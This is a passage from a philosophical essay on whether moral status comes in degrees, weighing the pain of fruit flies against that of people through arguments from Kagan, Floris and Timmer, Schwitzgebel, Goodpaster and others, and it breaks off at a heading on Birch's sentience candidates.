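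Counting something twice can be justified, though. A high earner would pay more tax than a low earner even at the same rate, and a progressive income tax also charges her a higher rate. This is consistent, but the government needs a separate reason for the higher rate, such as her ability to bear it. Similarly, Kagan needs a separate reason to discount the fly's suffering once he has taken its small capacity into account.

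Kagan offers an argument for degrees of moral status that concerns fairness. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 at most and a human's can reach 100, and the mouse is at 9 while the human is at 10. The mouse is doing almost as well as it can and the human is doing terribly, but the mouse has slightly less welfare. If we should give priority to whoever is worse off, and the two have equal status, we apparently have to help the mouse first. Kagan finds this impossible to take seriously. He avoids it by adjusting each being's welfare for its moral status, so that the mouse no longer counts as worse off.

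The argument doesn't work against unitarians who only want to produce the most welfare, because they don't give priority to the worse off. Delon adds that other facts could explain why we shouldn't move large amounts of resources to mice. He suspects Kagan of starting from the conclusion that we are not going to help rats and working back to their lower status.

The argument is stronger against unitarians who do care about equality. They could say that someone is badly off if her life falls far short of what it could be. The human would then come first, but only because beings with greater capacities have a claim to more welfare, which is close to the hierarchy these unitarians wanted to avoid.

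### A child and a fly in equal pain

Many people have a more direct reason to believe in degrees of moral status. If we could prevent only a child's pain or an equal pain in a fly, it seems obvious that we should help the child.

Unitarians can explain part of this reaction without giving the child's pain itself extra weight. We are sure that the child can feel pain but not that the fly can. If the probability that fruit flies are sentient is a third, the fly's *expected* pain is only a third of the child's. The child may also be frightened, remember the pain for years and have parents who suffer with her. We may also have special duties to children, as we do to our friends.

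To test the unitarian view, we have to remove these differences. Suppose we know that the fly feels, the pain lasts one second, nobody remembers it, and the child is a stranger whose parents never find out. We also have to make the pains equal. If the fly's greatest suffering is a hundredth of ours, an equal pain in the child would be extremely mild, perhaps a faint itch. We are then comparing a child's faint itch with the worst agony a fly can feel, and it is no longer obvious that the itch matters more.

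Some people will still favour the child, even after checking that they aren't imagining a worse pain for her. They would have to explain why her pain matters more. Her present rationality can't be the reason, because they would probably favour a newborn too. They could appeal to her being human or to what she will become, but those explanations face the objections that arose over embryos and disabled humans. Unless they can answer those objections, the intuition is only weak evidence for degrees of moral status.

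### One person and very many flies

The other argument for degrees is that no number of flies seems to outweigh a person. With the numbers above, a unitarian who adds up suffering would have to let one person undergo the worst suffering a person can to spare 101 flies the worst suffering a fly can. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews three recent books about which beings matter, including Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, and finds that their principles look radical at face value, though all three books play this down.

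A status weight doesn't solve the problem, because it only raises the number of flies needed to outweigh the person. A weight of 0.1 raises it from 101 to 1,001. A weight of one millionth raises it to just over a hundred million, and there are certainly more fruit flies than that. Anyone who thinks that no number of flies could be enough needs something other than a weight.

Small harms may not add up to a large one. The philosopher Jean Kazez suggests that it might make sense to save one very happy chimpanzee rather than a boatload of slightly happy squirrels. Unitarians can say this too, since they may hold the same view about harms to people. Many of us think that preventing mild headaches, however many, would not justify torturing somebody, even though everyone involved has the same moral status. If a fly's worst suffering is always small, the same principle implies that the suffering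 of any number of flies could not outweigh a person's severe suffering.

Schukraft doubts that this can work, because any line between harms that add up and harms that don't seems arbitrary. If no number of squirrels can outweigh a chimpanzee, it is unclear whether enough meerkats could, since they might be only a little happier than squirrels. This is a serious difficulty, but people who believe in degrees of moral status face a similar one if they give persons lexical priority over flies.

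A person also seems to have a right not to be sacrificed for the greater good. Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five others. All six have the same moral status, so the one can't be protected by having a higher status than the five. But hardly anyone objects to killing one fly to save five flies, so persons seem to have a protection that flies lack.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described this combination, without endorsing it, as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Many people's judgments lean that way. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues) found that people thought it more permissible to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. The studies show what people believe, but those beliefs could be a prejudice.

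One unitarian response is utilitarian. A utilitarian can deny that anyone has such a right at the most basic level, but still recommend that people act as if humans had it. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* points out that many of the good reasons for such rules apply only in human society. If doctors killed patients for their organs, people would be afraid to go to hospital, but flies wouldn't hear about a sacrificed fly. This explanation's weakness is that it depends on the consequences. If a doctor could kill one patient in complete secrecy and save five others, public fear would no longer be a reason against it, but most people would still think that he had wronged the patient.

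A unitarian could instead extend the protection to animals. Wendler's *A Test of 'Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People'* (2021) considers which trade-offs Nozick's formula would allow in medical research, and concludes that at least some limits on sacrificing individuals apply to sentient animals too. This is plausible for monkeys and dogs, but it is harder to believe that we may not kill one fly painlessly to save five others from a painful death.

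The best reply is probably that the right protects an interest that flies don't have. A person can decide what to do with her life and can refuse to be sacrificed. If she has an interest in controlling what happens to her, we can protect that interest equally in every being that has it, without giving her pains extra weight. DeGrazia and Millum hold a similar view.

Like their view, this one is still unitarian only if stronger rights don't amount to a higher status. Either way, a fly's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a person, but we may still cause pain to one fly to spare many others.

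## Can a threshold for moral status be anything but arbitrary?

A unitarian needs one line, between beings that matter for their own sake and things that don't, while someone who ranks persons above dogs and dogs above flies needs several. Either way, we can ask why a line falls exactly where it does. Sentience, rationality and self-awareness all seem to come in degrees, and a growing child passes through many of those degrees without any obvious jump.

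### The being that just misses

Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer examine this question in their 2025 paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. Suppose a being needs at least a certain degree of some property to have a certain moral status. A being with a slightly lower degree then lacks that status. The *arbitrariness objection* is that such a small difference does not justify treating the two beings differently. For example, if 5 units of autonomy are enough, it is hard to say why 4.9 are not.

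This objection is easy to confuse with two others. Suppose a fairground ride bars anyone under 120 centimetres. One parent complains that the rule should be based on age instead of height. Singer objects in a similar way to basing moral status on membership of the human species, which he considers morally irrelevant. Another parent complains that the rule ignores differences among the people it lets on. Similarly, it can seem odd that the difference between a mouse's mind and a dolphin's affects their status, while the difference between a young child's mind and an adult's does not.

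The arbitrariness objection resembles the complaint of a child 119 centimetres tall who is turned away from a ride with a 120-centimetre minimum. She may agree that height is what matters and that everyone above the line should get the same ride, but still ask why the line is at 120. The owner might have a good reason, such as that the safety bar slips off anyone shorter. Defenders of a moral threshold need a comparable reason for setting it at one degree rather than another.

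Even if we gave up the concept of moral status, as Sachs and Horta propose, we would still have to say how much sentience a being needs before we have obligations towards it.

### Is the line only vague?

The most common answer is that moral thresholds are vague and that this is fine. The philosopher Allen Buchanan bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and responding to reasons. He admits that its lower boundary may be fuzzy, but points out that clear cases remain on either side. The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that any threshold this important is bound to be vague.

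Floris and Timmer distinguish vagueness from arbitrariness. A threshold is arbitrary if we lack a good enough reason for putting it at one degree rather than another. It is vague if, for some degrees, there is no fact about whether they are enough, even if we know everything about the being. Tallness is vague, for example, because measuring a borderline person more carefully wouldn't settle whether they are tall.

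We can often narrow down a vague area. Nearly everyone agrees that a minimum voting age of three would be too low and one of thirty too high, and most people would probably accept one between sixteen and twenty-one. A defender of vague thresholds can say that the general location of the line is therefore not arbitrary. We only have to make an arbitrary decision about how to treat the few beings in the grey area, and we can err on the side of treating them well.

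Floris and Timmer reply that the grey area has edges too. If it runs from 4 to 6, we can ask why a being at 4 is a borderline case when a being at 3.9 definitely falls short. They say that without edges the grey area would spread over the whole scale. This doesn't seem to follow, because the edges can themselves be vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes borderline bald, but that doesn't make everyone borderline bald.

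Their other reply is better. Vagueness explains why we can't find the exact threshold, but it does not explain why so much should depend on which side of it a being falls. It does little harm to tell children they can play outside until dark, though nobody can say exactly when that is. But on many theories, beings just above the moral threshold have a strong right not to be killed, while those just below it may be sacrificed for others.

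### All-or-nothing properties

Another answer is to base moral status on a property that a being either has or lacks. Rawls based the equality of persons on their capacity for "moral personality", the ability to have a sense of justice and an idea of what is good for them. This is a range property, so everyone who has enough of the underlying abilities has it equally, but we still have to say how much is enough.

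Some all-or-nothing properties depend on underlying degrees in a way that isn't arbitrary. Water can be cold or very cold, but at normal pressure it freezes at 0°C because of its chemical structure. A student passes or fails an exam because the examiners have chosen a pass mark. Floris and Timmer argue that neither kind of explanation works for moral personality. No law of nature determines how much reasoning is enough, and a convention could reflect the prejudices of the people who made it, for example against disabled people or other species.

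We would still have to decide which abilities make something alive if we used life as the threshold, though it may look like a better candidate because it doesn't obviously depend on having enough of anything. Taylor says that a centre of life reproduces and adapts to changes around it. Floris and Timmer ask what non-arbitrary reason there is for including or excluding reproduction. A sterile mule can't reproduce, but it seems to have a good of its own as much as a horse does. If we dropped the reproduction requirement, we'd need to defend the shorter list.

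Basing moral status on relationships instead of abilities doesn't make a threshold less arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that relationships can be stronger or weaker, and that a child takes a more active part in one than a fetus does.

### Any amount is enough

Kagan avoids setting a minimum amount of autonomy by holding that a being with any autonomy at all has at least weak rights against being sacrificed for the greater good. He thinks more autonomous beings have stronger rights. It also seems reasonable to respect the choices only of beings that can make choices, since an animal that is almost able to choose still has no choices to respect.

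Floris and Timmer object that this only moves the problem. Making a choice requires being able to gather, understand and remember information, and these abilities come in degrees too. We would need to know how much of each adds up to the smallest possible amount of autonomy. We can't work this out from a known law, as we can with the freezing of water, because philosophers don't agree about what autonomy is.

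This reply seems less damaging than it sounds. If rights begin at almost nothing and grow with autonomy, a being near the starting point has very weak rights or none, so drawing the line slightly too high or too low would make little difference to how we should treat anyone. Similarly, the child at the fairground would have much less to complain about if the ride for people of 120 centimetres were only slightly better than the ride for people of 119.

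The main difficulty for Kagan's answer, a usual one for scalar views, is that some people would have stronger rights than others. If rights grew more slowly at higher levels of autonomy, these differences would be smaller, but they wouldn't disappear.

Alternatively, every being with any autonomy could have the same status. But Richard Arneson imagines a creature that makes three simple choices in its life, one per decade, such as to have lunch now. Few people would accept that this creature is our equal, as this view implies. Kagan ends up with a small number of practical levels, and we can ask why the lines between them are where they are.

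### A status for borderline beings

McMahan responds that if it would be arbitrary either to affirm or to deny that a being is autonomous, we should give it an intermediate moral status. On his view, the being really has this status, because there is nothing further to find out. Giving it this status therefore differs from treating it well in case it turns out to have full status.

An intermediate level replaces one large drop in protection with two smaller ones, but it also adds a second threshold. Each threshold needs a reason for excluding the beings just below it. The problem is smaller if, as he suggests, protection increases through the intermediate level.

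The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a similar way of filling the gap. If the abilities to feel pain, have preferences and feel emotions each gave a being some status, an animal that just missed the highest level might still have nearly as much. The entry also offers defenders of thresholds a more direct reply, that being able to do something important, even badly, is an achievement compared with not being able to do it at all. This could explain some difference in status, but not a very large one.

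### The moderate discontinuity view

Floris and Timmer conclude that thresholds are arbitrary but that theories of moral status can't do without them. Their solution, the *moderate discontinuity view*, is to make thresholds matter less. It consists of two claims:

- *The Moderate Claim*: beings close to a threshold, but on opposite sides of it, differ only moderately in moral status.
- *The Degree Claim*: if two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, that is because they are far from the threshold, not because the threshold lies between them.

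They illustrate the view with a scale on which the threshold for the higher status is 5. A mouse is below 4, a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6 and an adult is at 10. They reject the "strong" view, on which the dolphin's status is 4 and the child's is 10, and sketch three moderate alternatives. The table compares these views, with illustrative numbers for any values not given above.

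| | Degree of the property | Status on the strong view | Small step, then rising | Larger step, then level | No step, then level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year-old | 6 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

If these numbers measure how much a being's interests count, the child's interests count 2.5 times as much as the dolphin's on the strong view, and between 1.25 and about 1.6 times as much on the moderate views.

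Many philosophers believe both that all persons have equal moral status and that persons have a much higher status than any animal. Floris and Timmer argue that these beliefs are incompatible:

1. If all persons are equal, the adult has the same status as the three-year-old.
2. The three-year-old and the dolphin are close to the threshold on opposite sides, so the child's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's.
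3. The adult's status is therefore only moderately higher than the dolphin's.

We could avoid the conclusion by letting status keep rising above the threshold, as in the fourth column of the table. The adult would then be well above the dolphin, but also well above the child. Hardly anyone would say that young children matter less than adults, so Floris and Timmer give up the belief that persons are greatly superior. They think that, in practice, small medical improvements or human entertainment would not justify harming dolphins or apes, and that protecting these animals' habitats could take priority over expanding farms or tourism.

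### Does the argument succeed?

The argument is valid, but we can question the Moderate Claim. The law often attaches large consequences to arbitrary lines. A citizen may have no vote the day before her eighteenth birthday, and we accept this because there has to be a line and any line near that age would do. Kagan's practical approach to moral rules suggests a similar defence. Perhaps a sharp difference between persons and animals is justified if people would apply a more complicated rule badly.

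This defence suits people who think that moral boundaries are partly up to us. Godfrey-Smith holds that we discover which beings are sentient but decide where to put the boundaries of moral consideration. Even so, he thinks we must be able to justify treating similar cases differently. A voting age is fairly easy to justify because everyone who lives long enough gets a vote, whereas a dolphin that falls below a threshold for moral status will stay below it all its life.

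A better objection is that some animals may be lower on the scale. Suppose the dolphin is at 1 instead of 4, and persons all have a status of 6, as in the fifth column. Persons would then have six times the dolphin's status, and both the Moderate Claim and the Degree Claim would still be true. Status would rise gradually between the dolphin and the threshold, step up slightly at the threshold and stay level for all persons. So equality among persons conflicts with a marked superiority over *some* animals, namely those close to the threshold.

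A defender of human superiority might therefore try to put the line far above every animal. But if the line is too high, young children and many people with cognitive disabilities fall below it. If it is low enough to include all of them on the basis of their present abilities, it will probably be close to some animals. This argument relies on the same overlap between humans and animals that is already a problem for theories based on mental capacities. Someone who thinks that being human or having the potential to become rational makes up for a lack of present abilities could deny that the child is close to the dolphin, but would then have to answer the objections to basing moral status on species or potential.

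The argument does little to raise the fly's moral status. If a fly that can feel is at 0.1 on the scale and its status is also 0.1, a person with a status of 6 counts for sixty times as much. We can accept that all persons are equal and that no single step on the scale is large, and still hold that the fly matters far less than we do.

### The line beneath the fly

If flies feel anything, the threshold that matters most for them is the one between having no moral status and having some. Floris and Timmer think this line is arbitrary too and should also mark only a moderate change. If they are right, that is a reason to expect primitive moral status to exist, because if beings just above the line must differ only slightly from those just below it, the lowest status above none must be low.

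The same reasoning leads unitarians to an absurd conclusion. If a barely sentient being has only slightly more status than a being with none, and adult humans have the same status as the barely sentient being, then adult humans also have only slightly more status than a being with none.

A unitarian can reply that crossing the threshold may change very little about how we should treat a being. A barely sentient being might have almost nothing at stake, even if we give its interests full weight. This reply works if the simplest sentient animals have only faint pleasures and pains. If they can suffer intensely, crossing the threshold greatly changes how we should treat them.

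Another possibility is that the lowest threshold for moral status is a natural boundary. In a note, Floris and Timmer discuss "click" views, on which certain combinations of abilities produce a new property and slightly different combinations don't. They think this is more plausible for consciousness than for autonomy. If consciousness arises this way, a theory that gives moral status to every conscious being has a threshold that isn't arbitrary.

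### Could experience have begun gradually?

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue that being conscious does not come in degrees. A creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and they think having one is all or nothing, like membership of the United Nations. On this view, someone who is wide awake may be conscious of more things than someone who is mildly sedated without being more conscious.

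Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, thinks this view fits badly with evolution. Complex traits evolve through many small changes. If materialism is true, experience depends on traits like these, so it probably arose gradually too. If experience had appeared suddenly while the biology changed smoothly, that would look like dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical. He allows that the biology itself could have changed suddenly, but he prefers to make sense of stages at which experience was partly present.

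Godfrey-Smith thinks a point of view became more definite through a series of evolutionary changes, without there being a first animal that had one. He sketches how this might have happened. Even single cells detect what is around them and respond in ways that serve their needs. Early nervous systems probably helped animals coordinate the movements of larger bodies. Later animals, with a left and a right side, also had to distinguish the effects of their own movements from other changes around them. Even *C. elegans* has some circuits for this, which give it a simple way of tracking the difference between itself and everything else. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals that hunted or fled from one another developed better senses and linked them to the control of their movements.

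Godfrey-Smith compares experience with life. Biologists now know that viruses have some features of living things and lack others, though people might once have insisted that everything is either alive or not. We can call a virus "not fully alive", but describing what it does is more informative. He expects more precise terms to replace the word "experience" in the same way.

Godfrey-Smith's view does not imply that bacteria and plants are conscious, just as the fact that height comes in degrees does not make short people tall. In his later lecture, he places plants outside the grey area and says that insects are probably sentient. He finds fly larvae and snails less clear. After a harmful event such as an electric shock, these animals can become more sensitive in general, which he considers a very faint version of a response that suggests feeling in more complex animals.

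This history makes a gradual beginning plausible, but it doesn't rule out a sharp one, because gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when a bridge weakens for years and then suddenly collapses. To rule out a sharp beginning, we need to consider whether consciousness is likely to depend on a sudden change.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. He defines a borderline case as a creature for which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be it. The first two options are hard to believe. Most people who accept them still need to distinguish ordinary minds from stones or electrons, so they face much the same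 choice between a sharp line and borderline cases.

Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On some theories, information becomes conscious when it is shared widely enough across the brain, and on others an animal is conscious if it can learn flexibly enough. Few people expect experience to begin at an exact amount of sharing or flexibility. Schwitzgebel considers two ways there could still be a sharp line.

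A threshold for moral status might not be arbitrary if consciousness arrived suddenly and changed a great deal, as freezing changes water. Ice differs from water in many ways at once. You can cut a block out of it, for example, or stand a coin on it. But we don't find that animals divide into those with a whole set of abilities and those with none of them, or that a fetus or baby suddenly gains them all. If consciousness does switch on without changing much else, it seems to have hardly any effect on what animals do, which most of us don't believe.

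The other possibility is that consciousness begins with a tiny amount, as a person's wealth might begin with one penny. We wouldn't expect to notice so little experience, but it is hard to think of an animal that would have only that much. A lizard can see a great deal, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than one dim grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. We may have to go down to something as simple as a thermostat to find so little experience.

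This reasoning applies well to the fruit fly, which has complex eyes. If it definitely has experiences, they are probably much richer than a single flicker. So although a fly is near the bottom of the moral scale, its experience may not be close to the minimum possible.

The main objection to borderline consciousness is that we can't imagine it. We can imagine a snail having a very dull experience or none, but a dull experience is still definitely an experience, just as a dim light is definitely on. Schwitzgebel replies that imagining it is an impossible requirement. If we could imagine what it is like to be in a borderline state, there would definitely be something it is like, and the state wouldn't be borderline. It would be equally unfair to refuse to believe in a borderline shade of green until it matched a clear sample of green.

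The philosopher Michael Antony argues that to understand a vague concept we must be able to conceive of its borderline cases, and that we can't do this for consciousness. Schwitzgebel suggests that we may not fully understand our own concept. People in 1500 might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that a sharp line separates living from non-living things. They could still have talked about gold and life, even though gold is in fact sharply distinct from lead and life has borderline cases.

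Schwitzgebel gives good reasons to reject a sharp line if consciousness depends on ordinary brain processes. He accepts that someone who is certain that borderline consciousness is impossible could instead conclude that consciousness depends on something else. Most scientists would be reluctant to accept that conclusion just to keep the line sharp.

### The borderline fly

If Schwitzgebel is right, there could be another kind of fruit fly besides the feeling fly, the neutral fly and the fly without experience. For this *borderline fly*, a burn would be neither definitely painful nor definitely painless. When we don't know whether a real fly feels pain, we can estimate the probability that it does and treat it accordingly, and better evidence would help. But even a complete understanding of the borderline fly's brain would not give a yes-or-no answer to whether the burn hurts.

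A borderline pain is different from a very mild one. A mild pain definitely hurts, so a unitarian can give it the same weight as an equally mild pain in a person. But it is unclear which pain in a person to compare with a state that doesn't definitely hurt. A unitarian could say that there is no fact about whether the fly's interest counts, or could give the interest less weight because it is only partly there. The second option looks much like giving the fly a degree of moral status, although the unitarian would say instead that the fly has an interest to some degree.

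If consciousness begins sharply and moral status depends on it, there is a definite boundary between no moral status and the lowest moral status, even if we can't find it. Whether the lowest status is small depends on how much the first experience matters. The simplest conscious animals might have a substantial moral claim on us if consciousness suddenly began with rich feelings, but almost none if it began with a minimal amount of experience.

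If consciousness emerges gradually, there may be no lowest level of moral status above zero, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. "Primitive moral status" would then refer to a range near the bottom of the scale with no sharp boundaries. The term would still be useful, and a being in the upper part of that range could definitely have some moral status.

Godfrey-Smith suggests how a graded view might work, crediting a comment by the philosopher Selim Berker. A being's interests could be more *worthy* of consideration the more clearly the being is sentient. This would give the borderline fly a little consideration without requiring us to decide whether it is conscious. However, "more clearly sentient" must refer to how fully sentience is present, not to how good our evidence is. Otherwise an animal would gain moral status whenever we found better evidence that it is sentient.

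He also suggests that different features of sentience could call for different kinds of consideration. Suppose a larva becomes generally more sensitive after an injury but can't weigh harm against reward. We might have a weak reason not to cause this lasting sensitivity, but not the further reasons we'd have if the larva could also be frustrated or afraid. It is hard to explain, though, why the sensitivity matters at all if it does not definitely feel like anything. We care about the sensitivity of a person's sunburnt skin because it hurts.

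## Can we ask whether something matters without granting it full status?

In "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster separated several questions that people often confuse when they ask whether something matters. He asked what a thing must be like for every moral agent to owe it some consideration. He called such a thing *morally considerable*, and being morally considerable means much the same as having moral status.

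He thought that being alive is enough to be morally considerable. The capacity for pleasure and pain seems to have evolved because it helps organisms avoid threats to their lives, and he took this to suggest, but not prove, that feeling is secondary to life. On that view, grass and all three versions of the fly are morally considerable. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings matter can still use his distinctions, because they don't depend on his answer.

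### Considerability, significance and rights

Goodpaster distinguished considerability from *moral significance*, which is how much a thing counts when its claims conflict with those of others. We can ask whether a tree deserves any consideration without asking whether it deserves more or less than a dog. He didn't expect the same property to determine both. For instance, a thing might deserve some consideration because it is alive, while how much it deserves depends on the richness of its mind.

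Goodpaster also distinguished considerability from rights. People who say that animals have rights sometimes mean only that we should take animals into account. In a narrower sense, a right is a special kind of claim, such as one that others may not override just because they would gain by it. He left open whether everything that deserves consideration has rights in this narrower sense.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) applies both distinctions to eating meat. Even if we knew that all sentient animals deserve moral consideration, we couldn't tell whether eating them is wrong without also knowing whether they have rights, or how to weigh their interests against everyone else's.

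Even if flies matter morally, it doesn't follow that killing them is wrong. A common reason for refusing them any moral status is that granting them a little seems to commit us to granting them everything. On this reasoning, if flies matter, it is wrong to kill them, and because driving in summer kills them, we would have to stop. But the first step needs a further premise, either that a fly's life counts for more than the driver's reason for travelling or that flies have a right not to be killed. Neither follows from the fact that flies matter. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes harming a being with moral status as bad in at least one respect, so any full justification has to take the harm into account. A driver on her way to work can probably meet that condition.

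A being's claims can be worth considering even if they are nearly always outweighed, because a very weak claim can settle a choice when little else depends on it. For example, a café owner might have to choose between flypaper, which holds flies alive for hours, and an equally cheap trap that kills them at once. If flies can feel and matter even slightly, she has a reason to buy the trap, but if they don't matter, she has no reason to prefer either.

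These distinctions don't remove the worry completely. A unitarian can accept that considerability and significance are different questions and still argue that a fly's pain must have the same weight as an equal pain in a person. Goodpaster's point is only that the claim of equal weight needs a separate argument. Also, if we kill an enormous number of flies, giving each one very little weight may still mean giving a great deal to flies as a whole.

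### What we can acknowledge and what we can act on

Goodpaster also distinguished regulative from operative considerability. A thing has *regulative* considerability if we should acknowledge, as an ideal, that it deserves consideration. It has *operative* considerability for a person if she can take it into account when deciding what to do, given constraints such as her psychology and her need for food. Someone might have to acknowledge the claims of all living things but be able to act on the claims of far fewer.

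He used this to answer the objection that nobody could live by a principle of respect for all life, since we have to eat. He replied that the principle requires us to be sensitive and aware, but not to starve.

People also differ in what they can act on. Some Jain monks and nuns sweep the ground in front of them to avoid crushing insects, which a postal worker could hardly do on her rounds. A fruit grower whose only way to protect his crop is a slow poison may be able to do nothing for the flies this year, but a good deal next year if somebody invents a quicker poison.

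People can easily confuse "I can't" with "I would rather not". A factory farmer could say that he acknowledges the claims of his pigs in principle but can't afford to act on them. To stop the distinction from excusing everything, we have to ask what someone would have to give up to act on the claim. The farmer might have to give up part of his profit, while someone who tried to avoid killing any insect would have to give up most of a normal life.

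### One claim at a time

Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2021), in *How Much Moral Status Could Artificial Intelligence Ever Achieve?*, go further than Goodpaster and question whether a being has one overall level of moral status. They suggest that how much status it has can depend on the moral reason at issue, the circumstances and the purpose of asking. So we would ask which moral claims a fly has and how strong each one is, instead of asking whether it has moral status.

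For the feeling fly, the claim not to suffer pain is the easiest to defend. A claim not to be killed is harder to defend, because it depends on whether the fly loses anything by dying. A claim not to be deceived or coerced makes no sense for a fly, since it has no beliefs about its own life for us to manipulate. The claim not to suffer pain doesn't apply to the neutral fly. If the neutral fly has any claim, it might be to go on having experiences, or to reach the fruit it is heading for.

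The force of a fly's moral claims also depends on the circumstances. Geneticists routinely knock fruit flies out with carbon dioxide before sorting them under a microscope. Cutting an unconscious fly causes it no pain, so a claim against pain gives no reason to avoid cutting it, although a claim not to be killed would still apply. Whether the claims are strong enough also depends on the purpose. They might justify a laboratory in requiring an anaesthetic but fall far short of justifying a court in appointing someone to represent the fly.

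James Rachels also linked particular characteristics to particular kinds of treatment. Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* describes pluralists who do something similar on a larger scale. They might hold that living things have rights connected with biological flourishing, sentient beings have rights connected with experience, and rational beings have rights connected with agency. A pluralist could then say that even a fly without experience has a claim not to be damaged needlessly, and that a fly that can feel also has a claim against pain.

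Some disputes disappear once people consider each claim separately. If one person says that flies have moral status because it would be wrong to torture them, and another denies it because swatting them is not wrong, they may not disagree about anything. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer expect their proposal to resolve only some debates. Two people who understand that the question is about pain can still disagree about whether a fly's pain counts as much as a person's.

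We can still ask whether something has moral status at all if we define moral status as having at least one claim for one's own sake. A fingernail has no such claims, while a fly might have one weak one. We can use the right-by-right approach to find out whether something has moral status. We will still have to say how much of each relevant ability is enough, and there will be more borderline cases because each claim has its own. These cases should be less worrying, though, since a being that just misses one claim may still have the others.

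Full status is harder to divide into separate claims. It includes a protection against being sacrificed for the greater good, and this protection seems to limit how we may trade any of a person's claims, such as those about pain and freedom, against the claims of others, rather than being a further claim of the same kind. Someone who considers claims one at a time has to decide whether the protection belongs to each claim or to the person as a whole. If it belongs to the person, we again need something like overall status.

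### Ten thousand flies

So far we have asked how little we could owe a fly if we knew everything about it. We don't, and it is easy to confuse doubt about whether flies matter with the belief that they matter slightly. People with either attitude might say that a fly counts for a thousandth of a person, but they would mean different things by it.

Imagine a treatment for fruit that would cause 10,000 flies an hour of pain, and compare each fly's pain with an equal pain in a person. On the first view, we are certain that each fly's pain has a thousandth of the weight. The flies' pain then matters exactly as much as the same pain in ten people:

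10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

On the second view, there is one chance in a thousand that all the flies have full moral status, and otherwise they have none. The expected value, which is each possible result multiplied by its probability and then added up, is the same:

(999/1,000 × 0) + (1/1,000 × 10,000) = 10

But on this view, the flies' pain almost certainly doesn't matter at all, and if it does, the treatment is about as bad as torturing 10,000 people. The flies don't count for ten people in either case.

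The second view assumes that either all the flies matter or none do. This is realistic because our main doubt is about what fly brains can do in general. It would be different if each fly had a separate chance of mattering, as if ten people were hidden among thousands of shop dummies.

| | Certain small weight | One chance for all the flies | A separate chance for each fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of people | 10 | 10 | 10 |
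| Actual number | Always 10 | 0, or very rarely 10,000 | Between 4 and 16 in about 96% of cases |
| Chance that no fly matters | None | 99.9% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| What research could show | Nothing that would change the weight | Whether flies matter | Which flies matter |

The difference affects what we should do, first because research is worth doing only if it could change our decision. Say the treatment would spare twenty people the same hour of pain. If we go only by expected value, both views recommend it, with a net benefit equal to sparing ten people. Now suppose someone offers a perfect test of whether flies matter. If we already know that each fly has a thousandth of a person's weight, the test is useless. If instead there is one chance in a thousand that they all have full status, then 999 times in a thousand we will learn that the flies don't matter and help the twenty people,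 and otherwise we will leave the flies alone. The expected benefit rises from 10 to 19.98, so it would be worth letting nine of the twenty people suffer to get the result.

The test can also reverse a decision not to use the treatment. If the treatment would spare only five people, both views imply that we should not use it, but the test would very probably show that we could. No such test exists. An imperfect one would still be useful if its result could change our minds, and so would a delay that gave researchers time to improve it. This assumes that our doubt is about flies. If we know everything about their brains and are unsure only whether, for example, being alive is enough for moral status, we need better arguments rather than more experiments.

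The two views also differ over rights. We may sacrifice a being that has a small weight and no other protection when the benefits are large enough. Full status would forbid torturing 10,000 flies to spare twenty people, or even 20,000 people. So if there is a small chance that the flies have full status, there is a small chance that we are violating a great many rights, and counting the flies as "ten people" leaves out that risk.

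It isn't obvious how to take account of such a risk. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes shouldn't shoot for fun if there is one chance in a thousand that it is a child. Yet we accept some small chance of killing people when we drive. It seems to matter why we take the risk and whether we have done what we reasonably could to reduce it. Such precautions make no sense when we are certain that something has a small moral weight, because we are then weighing a known harm and have no risk to reduce.

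Finally, people disagree about how to treat risk. Someone especially anxious to avoid catastrophes will worry more about the one chance in a thousand, while someone who thinks we may ignore chances that small will worry only about the small weight that is certain.

Published estimates can combine the chance that an animal has feelings with how strong those feelings would be. Rethink Priorities' median figure of 0.013 for the black soldier fly does this. Two people could accept that figure and still have good reasons to act differently, if one thinks the fly is very unlikely to feel anything and the other is certain that it feels, but only faintly.

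### A compromise that is certainly wrong

If flies have either full status or none, treating them as though they had a little can't be the best option, but it may still be right if we don't know which status they have. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can give her patient one of three drugs. The first will relieve his skin complaint without curing it. One of the other two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

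Moderate precautions towards flies can be like the first drug. They are wasted effort if flies don't matter and far too little if flies matter a great deal, but they avoid the worst result of either mistake. Describing these precautions as the flies' moral status confuses how we act under uncertainty with how much flies matter. A geneticist who anaesthetises her flies in case they feel pain need not think that their pain matters only a little. If she became sure that they feel intense pain, she might decide that anaesthetic alone was not enough, and if she became sure that they feel nothing, she could stop using it.

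We can be uncertain and believe in partial status at the same time, as most people who think about flies probably do. They doubt that flies feel, and they think that if flies do feel, each one matters much less than a person. For them, a fly's possible moral importance ranges from none to a little, so a compromise requires less sacrifice and is less likely to be badly wrong.

### Birch's sentience candidates

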